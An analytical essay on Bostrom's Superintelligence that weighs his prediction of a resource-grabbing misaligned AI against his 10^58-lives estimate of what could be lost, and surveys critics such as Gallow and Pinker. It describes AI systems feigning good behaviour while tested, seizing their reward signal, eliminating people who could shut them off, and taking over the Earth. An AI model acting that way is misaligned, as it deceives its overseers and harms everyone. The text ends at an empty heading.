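# Cosmic resources as mechanism and as measure of loss in Bostrom's Superintelligence

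## The two claims Bostrom makes about the universe

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what could happen if people built machines far better than themselves at almost every kind of thinking. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford at the time. He argued that the first such machine could well end up controlling the world, that its goals need not be humane, and that human extinction was plausible unless its makers took great care beforehand. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million to AI safety research, as Miles Brundage reported in his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015).

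In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects an AI with some goal of its own to spread outward from the Earth and take whatever it can reach, including the things people need to stay alive, because it could find a use for almost any amount of matter and energy. He also estimates that the reachable stars could support 10^58 or more lives, and he uses that number to measure what is at stake. The first claim is a prediction and the second is a value judgment, though the two are easy to confuse. A reader who thinks that lives which never begin are no loss will want to know how much of Bostrom's case remains without the second claim.

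Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* starts on page 115 of the 2014 hardback and on page 140 of the 2016 paperback. The web post *How big is the cosmic endowment* cites pages 122–3 for the estimate of future lives, while the EA Forum's *Infrastructure profusion*, a short reference entry, cites pages 122–125 for the passage on AIs that turn the universe into equipment. Both citations are correct, but they use different editions. All page numbers below refer to the hardback.

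### From an intelligence explosion to ruin

Bostrom defines a superintelligence, in the definition quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*, as a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz does not qualify because it beats people at chess but can do nothing else. The definition includes no date, and Bostrom says in his preface that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near.

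The route he worries about most is an intelligence explosion. Bostrom traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work would therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. Bostrom turns this into a ratio. A system's intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the "optimization power" O that goes into improving it (roughly, skilled effort) divided by its "recalcitrance" R, which is how hard it is to improve:

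dI/dt = O / R

At first O comes from the developers and the outside world. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in I raises O and brings the next gain sooner. One of his examples assumes that R is inversely proportional to the system's capability. After the crossover, a system whose capability had been doubling every 18 months takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to grow a thousandfold. He offers the curve only as an illustration, because nobody knows much about how R behaves at that level.

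Brundage collects three objections to this. The economist Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just our name for having many good mental skills, so no single project could improve it at one point and leave everybody else behind. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more money on a technology makes it advance much faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested in 2015 that growing complexity might limit machines, as it may already have limited human brains. *Superintelligence 8*, an instalment of a 2014 online reading group, includes a fourth objection, from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, that a large gain in intelligence may not bring an equally large gain in power. If these critics are right, no single AI gets far enough ahead to take whatever it wants. Whether they are right does not depend on how many lives the stars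 could support.

Getting ahead matters because it could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to take complete control of the world. A six-month lead could be enough. Bostrom imagines that going from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with nine months before the crossover and three months after it. A project that starts six months before its nearest rival then finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and can use that time to disable it. Leads of that size are common. By his count, the United States and the Soviet Union were about 49 months apart in building a fission bomb and about one month apart in putting a person into space.

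A winner that suppressed all its competitors would form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A democratic world government or a global tyranny would also be a singleton, but the kind that worries him is a single AI.

What a superintelligence would do with its power depends on its final goal, which it wants for its own sake. It wants its instrumental goals only as means. If a woman saves up to visit her sister, the visit is her final goal and the money is an instrumental one. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, so an agent can plan brilliantly for a pointless end. Brundage imagines somebody as clever as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in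 a yard for the rest of his life. This would be strange in a human being, but not contradictory. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. For example, a mind that could rewrite itself and badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis establishes only that a superintelligence could have an inhumane goal. To argue that such a goal is the default, Bostrom adds on page 116 that it is technically a lot easier to build an AI that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Without a special effort, the first superintelligence may therefore have a goal that was easier to build in. Researchers now call such an AI misaligned, meaning that its final goals conflict with what people want or would endorse. Bostrom calls it "unfriendly".

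In Chapter 8, Bostrom combines three earlier claims. The first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, it could easily have a final goal that no human shares, and it would probably have reasons to keep gathering resources without limit, because matter and energy are useful for nearly any purpose. Human bodies are made of usable atoms, and people depend on many more resources around them. He concludes that "the outcome could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He argues that testing the system first would not prove it safe, because a misaligned AI clever enough to understand its position would behave well until it was too strong to stop.

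Bostrom's claim is more guarded than its reputation suggests. He describes his reasoning as the outline of an argument, with loose ends, and ruin as "a plausible default outcome", which is much weaker than a forecast. Most of the later chapters are about ways to avoid ruin, either by limiting what the AI can do or by giving it better goals.

### Mechanism and loss side by side

Bostrom calls all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use the cosmic endowment. It includes stars in nearby galaxies if a probe launched from Earth can get there, but not visible galaxies that the expansion of space will put out of range before any probe arrives. Bostrom makes two separate claims about this endowment.

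| | Mechanism claim | Loss claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A misaligned superintelligence would take resources without limit, and this would destroy or displace humanity | The lives that the reachable universe could have held are the measure of what such a catastrophe destroys |
| Kind of claim | A prediction about behaviour and its effects | A judgement of value, resting on a physical estimate |
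| Place in the book | Chapter 7, pp. 113–114; chapter 8, pp. 115–116 and 122–125 | Chapter 6, Box 7, pp. 101–103 |
| What would count against it | AIs that stop at modest holdings, or that leave people what they need | Good reason to think that lives which never begin are no loss; a universe that other civilisations already occupy |

A person can accept either claim without accepting the other. Someone who cares only about people already born can accept the mechanism claim and fear the AI because it would kill him and his children. Someone who is sure that engineers will keep every AI under control can still believe that 10^58 lives are at stake, and worry about an engineered plague instead.

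Bostrom does not keep the two claims apart. Box 7, which contains the estimate of lives, is in a chapter on what a superintelligence would be able to do, and most of the box is about capacity: how many stars are within reach and how much computation their energy could drive. He turns to what is at stake only at the end, where he writes that if one teardrop of joy stood for all the happiness in one such life, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. In chapter 7 he treats the same stars as raw material that is easy to collect, because one self-copying probe is enough to start the process, and he does not discuss what anyone would lose. On the first page of chapter 8, he writes that the AI's goals would determine the use of "humanity's cosmic endowment". The possessive implies that the stars are ours to lose, though he has not yet argued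 that they are.

The two claims are hardest to separate in what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, where an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal. In one of his examples, an AI whose job is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, converts the Solar System into computing hardware, along with the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. In another, an AI that runs a paperclip factory converts the Earth and then more and more of the observable universe. People die in both examples, but the only harm Bostrom names in his definition of infrastructure profusion, on page 123, is that humanity's potential for value goes unrealised. His definition of the mechanism therefore includes the loss, although the examples would be just as deadly if nobody had estimated the universe's resources.

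### Four ways of needing the loss claim

Whether the mechanism claim needs the loss claim depends on the purpose. There are at least four possible purposes, and the answer may differ between them.

One claim is the prediction that people will die. Whether an AI kills people depends on its goals, its abilities, and whether people are in its way or made of something it can use. The moral worth of the 10^58 unborn people doesn't affect this unless the AI cares about it. The resources of the physical universe might. An AI with billions of other stars to draw on could have less reason to bother with the Earth, or it could want the Earth's materials first in order to reach those stars sooner.

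Bostrom applies the term "existential catastrophe" to extinction and also to the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future. Suppose an AI lets everyone alive today and their descendants live comfortably on Earth, but keeps every other star for itself. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, defines existential catastrophe as the extinction of human civilisation, so this outcome would not count. Under Bostrom's definition it may well count, depending on how much the lost stars mattered. The outcome is the same under either definition, but the label influences what people fund and fear.

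The size of the loss directly affects how much money and talent this risk should get when malaria and pandemics need them too. If a research project lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, it saves about 8,000 lives on average, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Counting 10^58 future lives, it saves 10^52, and no other cause can compete. The smaller figure is still not negligible. Brundage concluded that an intelligence explosion deserved serious research straight away, and his review never mentioned the cosmic endowment. He was cooler about Bostrom's stronger claim that reducing the risk is the "essential task of our age". The cosmic figure may be needed to justify putting this risk above all others, but not to justify serious research on it.

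The last candidate is advice about speed. On page 103 Bostrom describes a patient and well-coordinated world that "could afford to go slow", putting off machine intelligence and other dangerous technologies until it had become wiser. On an impersonal view, which also counts the good lives that would otherwise never begin, this looks like sound advice, because nearly all of the endowment will still be there in a few centuries. A person-affecting view, in the sense used here, counts only effects on people who already exist. On that view every year of delay does harm, because some of the people who die in that year might have lived much longer with a superintelligence's help. Bostrom recognized this in 2014, in a section of chapter 14 headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed" (p. 245).

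## How taking resources leads to catastrophe

Bostrom's prediction that people will die depends on the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such agents to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had set out the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), arguing that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless somebody explicitly counteracted those tendencies. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) called Omohundro's work pioneering but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Bostrom pointed out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out tax returns,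 even though they do it to stay out of trouble.

Bostrom's own version is the instrumental convergence thesis, which he repeated almost word for word in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*. The thesis is that some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The five he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Resource acquisition is the one that brings the AI into conflict with people over the Earth.

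### Why the AI would not stop at enough

Bostrom thinks it is "entirely unwarranted" to expect a superintelligence without rivals to stop acquiring resources once it has enough computers to run its own mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. The expectation might come from a comparison with people, who gather far more than they need to live, in large part to gain status, mates, friends and influence. A superintelligence without rivals would have nobody to impress. Bostrom gives two reasons why it might still keep acquiring resources.

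One reason an AI might seek more resources is that advanced technology makes raw matter and energy useful for almost anything. The AI could use them to think faster and for longer, create new lives or simulated civilisations, keep backup copies of itself, and build defences around whatever it cared about. Bostrom thinks such projects could easily use up more than one planet.

The other reason is that collecting resources could take an AI little effort. Once it can make a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself, it needs only one successful launch, so even resources of little value to it could be worth collecting. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to collect distant stars, because it could use them to run computers that worked out better ways of using the planet, or to build stronger defences around it. Each improvement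 might be smaller than the one before, but if each also takes less effort than the last, the AI might never reach a point where it should stop.

The result would be a sphere of equipment centred on the Earth, growing at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of space put everything else out of reach. In an earlier essay, *The future of humanity*, Bostrom described a similar sphere as a possible outcome of a race to colonise space, without assuming that any AI had gone wrong.

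In the 2012 paper he sets several conditions on this prediction. The AI must have the technology to collect resources with little effort and turn them into something useful. The universe must be largely free of other intelligent life, because an AI that started late might find everything already taken. An AI that suspected it had powerful rivals, or that it was living in a simulation, would have further reasons to consider, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how these would change its behaviour. Most of these conditions concern the distant part of the expansion. An alien civilisation in another galaxy would limit how far the sphere could grow, but it would not protect people on Earth.

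### Why people die

The AI might have two reasons to harm people. Bostrom writes in a note that "human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." People are a threat because they could switch the AI off, change its goals or build a competitor.

Human bodies are not worth much as raw material. All eight billion together make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI short of carbon or iron would do better to mine them from the ground. The resources people live on are far more valuable to an AI. We need farmland, breathable air, a narrow range of temperatures and steady sunlight. An AI that covered the land with solar collectors, or heated the atmosphere with waste heat from its computers, could kill everyone without using their bodies as material.

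An AI could cause a catastrophe by taking resources without leaving the Earth. The Karlsruhe map of Bostrom's argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes a premise, labelled "Superpower", that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. The premise leaves open whether an AI with plenty of material elsewhere would also take the Earth's.

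Bostrom warns in chapter 8 that an AI's good behaviour early on does not guarantee good behaviour later. An AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would cooperate with people while it depended on them for electricity and repairs, because that would let it calculate more digits. It would destroy them once it expected to calculate more by doing so.

### Discounting and one more probe

An AI might care less about the future than about the present. Economists model this with a discount rate. Under exponential discounting, a benefit loses the same proportion of its value for each year of waiting. It seems that this should eventually stop the AI's expansion. If the AI spreads in all directions at a steady speed, the volume it reaches grows only with the cube of time, and exponential discounting always overtakes growth of that kind. Resources it would collect a hundred million years from now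 are worth practically nothing to it today.

Bostrom's reply, in a note to the 2012 paper, is that the cost of collecting them is worth practically nothing as well. Let a probe launched at time t cost C and bring in resources worth B after a further delay of d years, and let r be the discount rate. Seen from today, the launch is worth making if

B · e^(−r(t + d)) > C · e^(−rt)

The factor e^(−rt) cancels from both sides, leaving B · e^(−rd) > C, so the launch date doesn't affect the decision. The only timing that still matters is the wait between spending resources on the probe and getting something back, which Bostrom treats as a constant factor. If one more probe is worth sending today, one more will be worth sending in a hundred million years, provided the next target is equally good and equally close.

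That proviso matters more than the note suggests, because distances in space vary so much. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a probe that brings in resources after a century must return about 2.7 times what the AI put into it, which is easy for a machine that can take over a whole star system. After 7,000 years it must return more than 10^30 times as much, roughly the ratio of the Sun's mass to one kilogram. After 10,000 years, even gaining a large galaxy would not justify using one kilogram. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so this AI could have good reason to spread from star to star through the Milky Way but none to set out for Andromeda. A high enough discount rate could also prevent the first launch. Bostrom allows for this in another note, where he lists a very high discount rate among the reasons why a superintelligence might not develop a technology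 at all.

Discounting protects people much less than it protects distant galaxies. At 1 per cent a year, resources that arrive in ten years keep about 90 per cent of their value, and the Earth's resources are already within reach. An AI could discount the future too steeply to pursue another galaxy and still find it worthwhile to strip the Earth.

### Four machines

Bostrom's examples of infrastructure profusion show how the process might start from goals that sound harmless. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where an AI does what its makers asked in a way they never intended. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles. This AI doesn't need resources from other planets, or even much equipment,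 because it does harm by achieving its goal. In infrastructure profusion, the harm comes from what the AI builds to reach its goal, and the goal may have nothing to do with people.

Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to maximise its total future reward signal, a number that measures how well it is doing, with later reward counting for less. Programmers could easily write this goal in code, but would struggle to write "make people happy". The AI could take control of the signal and fix it at its highest value, as an addict might if he could supply himself forever. Danaher makes the same comparison and notes that addicts put great effort and ingenuity into getting the next dose.

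A machine that already receives the highest possible reward still has a reason to acquire resources, because they can help it keep that reward. If the signal can't rise above M and the discount rate is r, the total can't rise above M/r, however many stars the AI owns, and it reaches that total only if nothing ever interrupts the signal. Spare hardware, stronger defences and the removal of anyone who might shut it off would all make an interruption less likely. This makes the AI dangerous to the people on Earth, who could take its reward away.

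The AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Solar System because it doesn't know how much work the problem will take, and more hardware raises its chance of an answer. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short reference entry, tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. People die in this example although the AI never leaves the Solar System. They might survive if the hypothesis had a short proof that the AI could find and trust on its original computers, so the disaster depends on the problem being hard or on the AI expecting it to be.

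Luck of that kind could not save people from the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in a 2003 essay. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it can never finish. It is the only example in which the goal itself can use the whole universe. Everyone on Earth would be dead long before the AI had used even a tiny part of it.

Bostrom argues that limiting the number of paperclips might not stop an AI from taking resources either. The fourth machine has to make exactly thirty-two in the 2012 paper and a million in the book. A rational AI learns about the world from evidence, which can never make it absolutely certain that it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, its sensors might be faulty, or some of the paperclips might not meet the specification. So after making the last paperclip it checks the whole batch, then checks again, and perhaps makes some extras to be safe.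 In the book, Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to help it think of obscure ways it might have failed.

The fixed-number machine is dangerous only if its goal doesn't count the resources it uses as a loss. Suppose the AI starts with a 10 per cent doubt that it has succeeded, and each check cuts the remaining doubt to a tenth of what it was. The first check adds nine percentage points of confidence, the next adds 0.9, and the one after that 0.09. The gains soon become tiny but never reach zero. If nothing about checking counts against the AI's goal and it has nothing better to do, it goes on checking forever. Bostrom states both conditions in his note on the thirty-two paperclips. Now suppose the goal counts each check as a loss of one-millionth of the value of success. The AI stops after five checks, because a sixth would gain it slightly less than it would lose.

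### Goals that would let it stop

The programmers could design the AI to stop once it was, say, 95 per cent confident that it had made a million paperclips, instead of penalizing effort. It would then have no reason to keep checking after that, because it would gain nothing from extra confidence.

Bostrom still isn't satisfied because, as Danaher explains, nothing guarantees that the AI would reach 95 per cent in a way that a person would find natural. A modest factory might do it, but so might turning a continent into paperclip machinery. The threshold rules out unreliable plans but doesn't limit a plan's size. The AI could also estimate probabilities in an unfamiliar way and conclude that it needed far more equipment than an engineer would think necessary.

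This argument is weaker than the one about the maximiser, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has a reason to take the Earth, while one with a probability threshold only lacks a reason not to. Whether it does so depends on how it chooses between plans that are all good enough. If it took the first acceptable plan it thought of, it might well build a small factory and stop. Danaher says he doesn't know what to make of these replies. He suspects that Bostrom may be right, but finds it hard to say how seriously anyone should take such remote possibilities.

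In his account of the fixed-number machine, Bostrom says the problem would not arise for an AI whose motivation is "of a special kind", or whose goal penalises plans with "excessively wide-ranging impacts on the world". Researchers call such a penalty an impact penalty. It works like the penalty on checking, except that it applies to changes the AI makes to the world rather than to its own effort.

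It is hard to decide what to penalize. Members of the reading group discussed this at length in the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a later instalment. Some proposed limits on the AI's energy, its processing time or the area it could affect. Another suggested telling it to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise stopping the world from going on as usual. He argued that if the AI couldn't understand the part about the world, there was no reason to think it would understand the part about the paperclips.

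He is probably right that an AI would understand what its makers meant. But Bostrom's reply to such arguments is that an AI can understand this and still not care, because its final goal is whatever they wrote into it. The programmers would have to write "the world goes on as usual" into the goal itself, and that is much harder to define than a paperclip. Every action changes something, even buying wire, so they would need to specify which changes matter.

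The reading group's notes add two kinds of goal that remove much of an AI's reason to expand: those with short time horizons and those that are easy to achieve. An AI that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a factory that takes a year to build. If a goal is easy to achieve, working on it directly is usually better than spending years becoming more powerful first. However, the example of the thirty-two paperclips shows that an easy goal can require many resources if the AI insists on certainty.

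The notes also mention risk aversion, following a suggestion by Anna Salamon, because a cautious agent has less reason to make ambitious investments. A risk-averse AI might refuse to start a war it could lose, but it might also try to eliminate even a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody would switch it off.

### Pinker and the drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker is skeptical of stories like these. In a passage that *Superintelligence 12* quotes at length, he accuses people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that some humans want to conquer and kill because of how natural selection shaped our species' brains, and that a machine has no such history. Being smart, he writes, is not the same as wanting something. He asks why nobody imagines AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate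 anyone.

Bostrom agrees with much of this. His own orthogonality thesis is that intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, and *The Superintelligent Will* begins with a warning against attributing human motives to machines. But his argument does not require an AI that wishes to dominate or resents its makers. The paperclip maximiser takes control of the Earth because that helps it make paperclips, much as a builder clears a site to build on it. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* likewise attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. Pinker also calculates how unlikely it is that an evil genius could recruit helpers, keep them loyal and secretly build an army of robots. He may be right, but in Bostrom's scenario the makers are trying to build something useful and create the dangerous AI by accident.

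A member of the reading group raised a better objection, close to Pinker's. They argued that what matters is whether engineers build a mind around one objective and have it look for the best possible result, rather than any contrast between male and female. People don't live like that. They "satisfice", in the economist Herbert Simon's term, which means they settle for an answer that is good enough and go on to the next problem. They also have many goals at once, and an obsession with any one of them would soon interfere with the others. Another member replied that human minds are the messy products of evolution, and that a programmer could give an AI a single goal. A programmer could, but for ruin to be a plausible default, as Bostrom claims, engineers would have to build such an AI without meaning to, or build one whose many goals still add up to a desire for unlimited resources.

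### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an AI won't necessarily pursue resources just because they would be useful. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't intend to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather keep the time it would take. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what you would have to give up, the chance of failure and the alternatives. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be foolish to invent new technology first.

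Bostrom's defenders answer that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about the AI's desires. This reply is less convincing against the self-copying probe, which uses little matter and energy compared with what it brings in. But a machine that wants to calculate pi might still have a strong desire not to stop, even briefly, to launch one.

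To test the thesis properly, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He represents them by a function D that gives every possible history of the world, W, a number for how much Sia likes it. If P_A(W) is the probability of W, supposing that Sia takes action A, then the expected utility of the action is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W)

where the sum runs over all the possible histories. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Gallow then picks her desires at random. No history is expected to please her more than any other, her liking for each is as likely to be above the average as below it by any given amount, and knowing how much she likes some histories tells you nothing about the rest. Her desires can also concern what she does, as well as the results. Many earlier formal studies left this out, including work by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate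 Soares in 2015 and by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021.

Gallow proves that in a single decision between any two options, Sia is just as likely to prefer the first as the second. Sia is therefore no more likely to prefer destroying humanity to planting a garden than the reverse. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's first choice, but each of n options has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance, which is 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four.

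The chances differ because some actions have more predictable results. Suppose the numbers in D follow the same bell curve for every history. An action certain to produce one history has an expected utility that varies as widely as D itself. An action that might produce any of a hundred equally likely histories averages their values, so its expected utility varies only a tenth as much. The predictable action is therefore more likely to have either the highest or the lowest expected utility. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less up to chance. He sees no reason why it should favour gathering resources, since the results of new technology or greater intelligence are hard to predict.

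He finds two more biases when Sia has to make a series of decisions. First, she tends to keep her present desires. In his example, she can keep them and choose freely between a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. If the values of all the possible outcomes have the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three, because keeping them lets her choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her only one. Second, she tends to choose actions that leave her with more choices later. If she is offered a different prize every day and can take only one, she will probably pass up the first, because a later one is likely to be better.

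Gallow warns against assuming that an AI that wants to keep its options open would gather power and protect itself. Suppose Sia must choose between certain safety, after which she has no more choices to make, and a round of Russian roulette, which lets her choose again if she survives. Her bias towards further choices can lead her to choose roulette. Nor do the biases clearly favour killing people. People might interfere with Sia's plans, but they might also help her, and a world with other agents in it may give her more decisions to make. Even if extinction were somewhat more likely than some alternatives, it could still be very unlikely, just as a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034 but probably won't pick either.

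Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but gives only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default. The main reply is that he compares complete plans when he should compare first steps. Suppose Sia can achieve ten outcomes with what she has, and another 990 if she builds a factory first. If the values she assigns to all thousand come from the same distribution, her best outcome needs the factory 99 times out of 100. Nearly every version of Sia would therefore begin by building it, even though any single plan that includes the factory is no more likely to suit her than any single plan that doesn't. Bostrom's claim that resources are useful for a wide range of goals is about this first step.

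Gallow can accept the example, since it fits his own finding about later choices. But he can say that real factories have unpredictable results, which would count against building one, and that having resources isn't always the same as having more options. Which effect is stronger depends on the situation. The size of the universe makes little difference, because a planet's worth of new possibilities is already enough to make the first step attractive. If the factory opened up 99,000 further outcomes instead of 990, Sia's chance of needing it would rise only from 99 per cent to 99.99.

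A deeper disagreement is about what random desires are like. In Gallow's model, you can't infer from Sia's love of a world with a million paperclips what she thinks of a world with a million and one. Her desires have almost no pattern, so having more of something is usually no better for her than having less. Goals that people can describe are rarely like that. Someone who wants paperclips, digits of pi or healthy patients will usually value similar worlds similarly, and will often prefer more to less. Extra matter and energy are useful to an AI with such a goal, as Bostrom supposes.

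An AI's goals would come from its training rather than being drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow accepts that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. Training might produce modest goals that take few resources to satisfy, or open-ended goals that more resources would always help to advance. Gallow thinks that only careful empirical work on the desires of future AIs, if they have any, can settle how dangerous they would be.

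## How the figure of 10^58 lives is reached

Physics limits the resources that an AI or a civilisation could ever acquire, whatever its goals. Bostrom works out this limit in Box 7 of *Superintelligence* and uses it to estimate how many human lives those resources could support. He arrives at about 10^35 lives if people live on planets, and 10^58 if human minds run on computers. Both estimates start from the number of stars that a spacecraft from Earth could reach.

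### How far a probe can get

Probes could reach only a finite number of stars, because nothing can travel faster than light and the expansion of space keeps speeding up. According to Bostrom, probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars before the expansion put the rest permanently out of range. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they could reach about 2 × 10^20. He thinks a small fraction of the Solar System's resources would supply enough energy for either speed.

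Doubling the speed therefore brings about 33 times as many stars within reach. Doubling the distance travelled in every direction would by itself give only eight times the volume. The gain is larger because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, which shortens a slow probe's range by a larger proportion. The physicist Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, considers probes that collect fuel on the way to maintain their speed, which would take them further still. He adds that matter is constantly moving out of reach, so anyone who wants to combine the resources of many galaxy clusters has a reason to start early.

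For people on planets, Bostrom assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so. Each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, a billion years is 10^7 lifetimes, so each planet has room for 10^9 × 10^7 = 10^16 lives. With the faster probes, the total is

2 × 10^20 stars × 0.1 × 10^16 lives = 2 × 10^35 lives

which Bostrom rounds to 10^35. With the slower probes it would be 6 × 10^33.

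Pablo and Leo use the same 10^16 in an EA Forum reference entry on cosmic resources, for an Earth that keeps roughly its present population for another billion years. With today's eight billion people the figure would be nearer 10^17, so Bostrom's planets are sparsely populated. He thinks people could raise the total at least a hundredfold by packing planets more densely, or by dismantling the uninhabitable ones to build new Earths. They could make room for even more, perhaps 10^43 lives, by living on the inside surface of O'Neill cylinders, huge habitats whose spin replaces gravity.

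### From starlight to emulated lives

Bostrom's larger figure is for people who exist as software. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as the brain would. Emulated people could live together in virtual environments, and they would need electricity instead of farmland. Bostrom imagines supplying it by surrounding each star with a Dyson sphere, a system of solar collectors that captures most of the star's light.

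The table gives his calculation for the faster probes. It keeps the factors of two and three that he rounds away.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power from one star | Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun | 10^26 watts |
| Computing at one star | Computers close to the physical limit of efficiency | 10^47 operations per second |
| Computing at all reachable stars | 10^47 × 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^67 operations per second |
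| Total over the stars' lifetimes | 2 × 10^67 × 10^18 seconds | 2 × 10^85 operations |
| Cost of one emulated life | 10^18 operations per second for 100 years (3.2 × 10^9 seconds) | 3.2 × 10^27 operations |
| Number of lives | 2 × 10^85 ÷ 3.2 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^57 lives |

In the passage as given in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom rounds the total to 10^85 operations and the number needed per life to 10^27, which gives 10^58 lives. He writes "at least" 10^58, which is slightly more than his inputs support. With the slower probes, the figure would be about 2 × 10^56. Both differences matter little compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

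The step from watts to operations relies on Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. The limit is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so 10^26 watts would pay for 3.5 × 10^46 erasures a second. The Sun's actual output is nearly four times as high, which brings the number to a little over 10^47. Bostrom's figure is therefore about right for computers that work almost perfectly at room temperature and erase one bit per operation. Today's computers use far more energy than that.

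Bostrom's figure for a star's lifetime, 10^18 seconds, is about 32 billion years, roughly three times as long as the Sun will shine. He also rounds the Sun's power down, so the total energy comes out about right. Treating every star as if it were the Sun is probably the larger error, since most stars are smaller and dimmer.

On these numbers each star would run 10^29 minds at once, each using a thousandth of a watt. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, assumes 20 watts for a digital mind, about as much as a human brain uses. Bostrom's biological estimate has an average of only 10^8 people per star, and this difference in density accounts for nearly all of the jump from 10^35 to 10^58. The rest comes from running the computers for about 30 times as long as the planets stay habitable.

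### What could make the figure smaller

Bostrom explicitly states one condition, that no other civilisation already occupies the stars. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) repeats this condition when it restates the estimate as 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, 10^35 biological lives and 10^58 or more digital minds.

Robin Hanson has since argued that fast-expanding civilisations, which he calls "grabby", may be fairly common. He thinks humanity's early appearance in the history of the universe would be less surprising if such civilisations were soon going to fill it and leave no room for latecomers. If he is right, our descendants, or an AI from Earth, would meet other civilisations long before the expansion of space stopped them. Even a thousandth of the stars that Bostrom counts would leave room for 10^55 lives.

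An empty sky is weaker evidence against such neighbours than it seems. In Olson's model, civilisations arise at random places and spread outwards until they meet. Light from a fast-spreading civilisation arrives only shortly before the civilisation itself, so an observer has little time to see it coming.

The estimate also depends on emulated people having experiences. If software can't feel anything, the figure to use is 10^35 lives, or 10^43 with O'Neill cylinders. The lives must also be worth living, because if the emulated people were miserable, 10^58 would measure potential suffering. Bostrom stipulates that the lives are "rich and happy", and he ends the box by urging readers to make sure that they are.

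Bostrom and colleagues mention the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation that ends soon after superintelligence arrives, in which case most of the stars we think we could reach may not be there to use.

### What could make it larger

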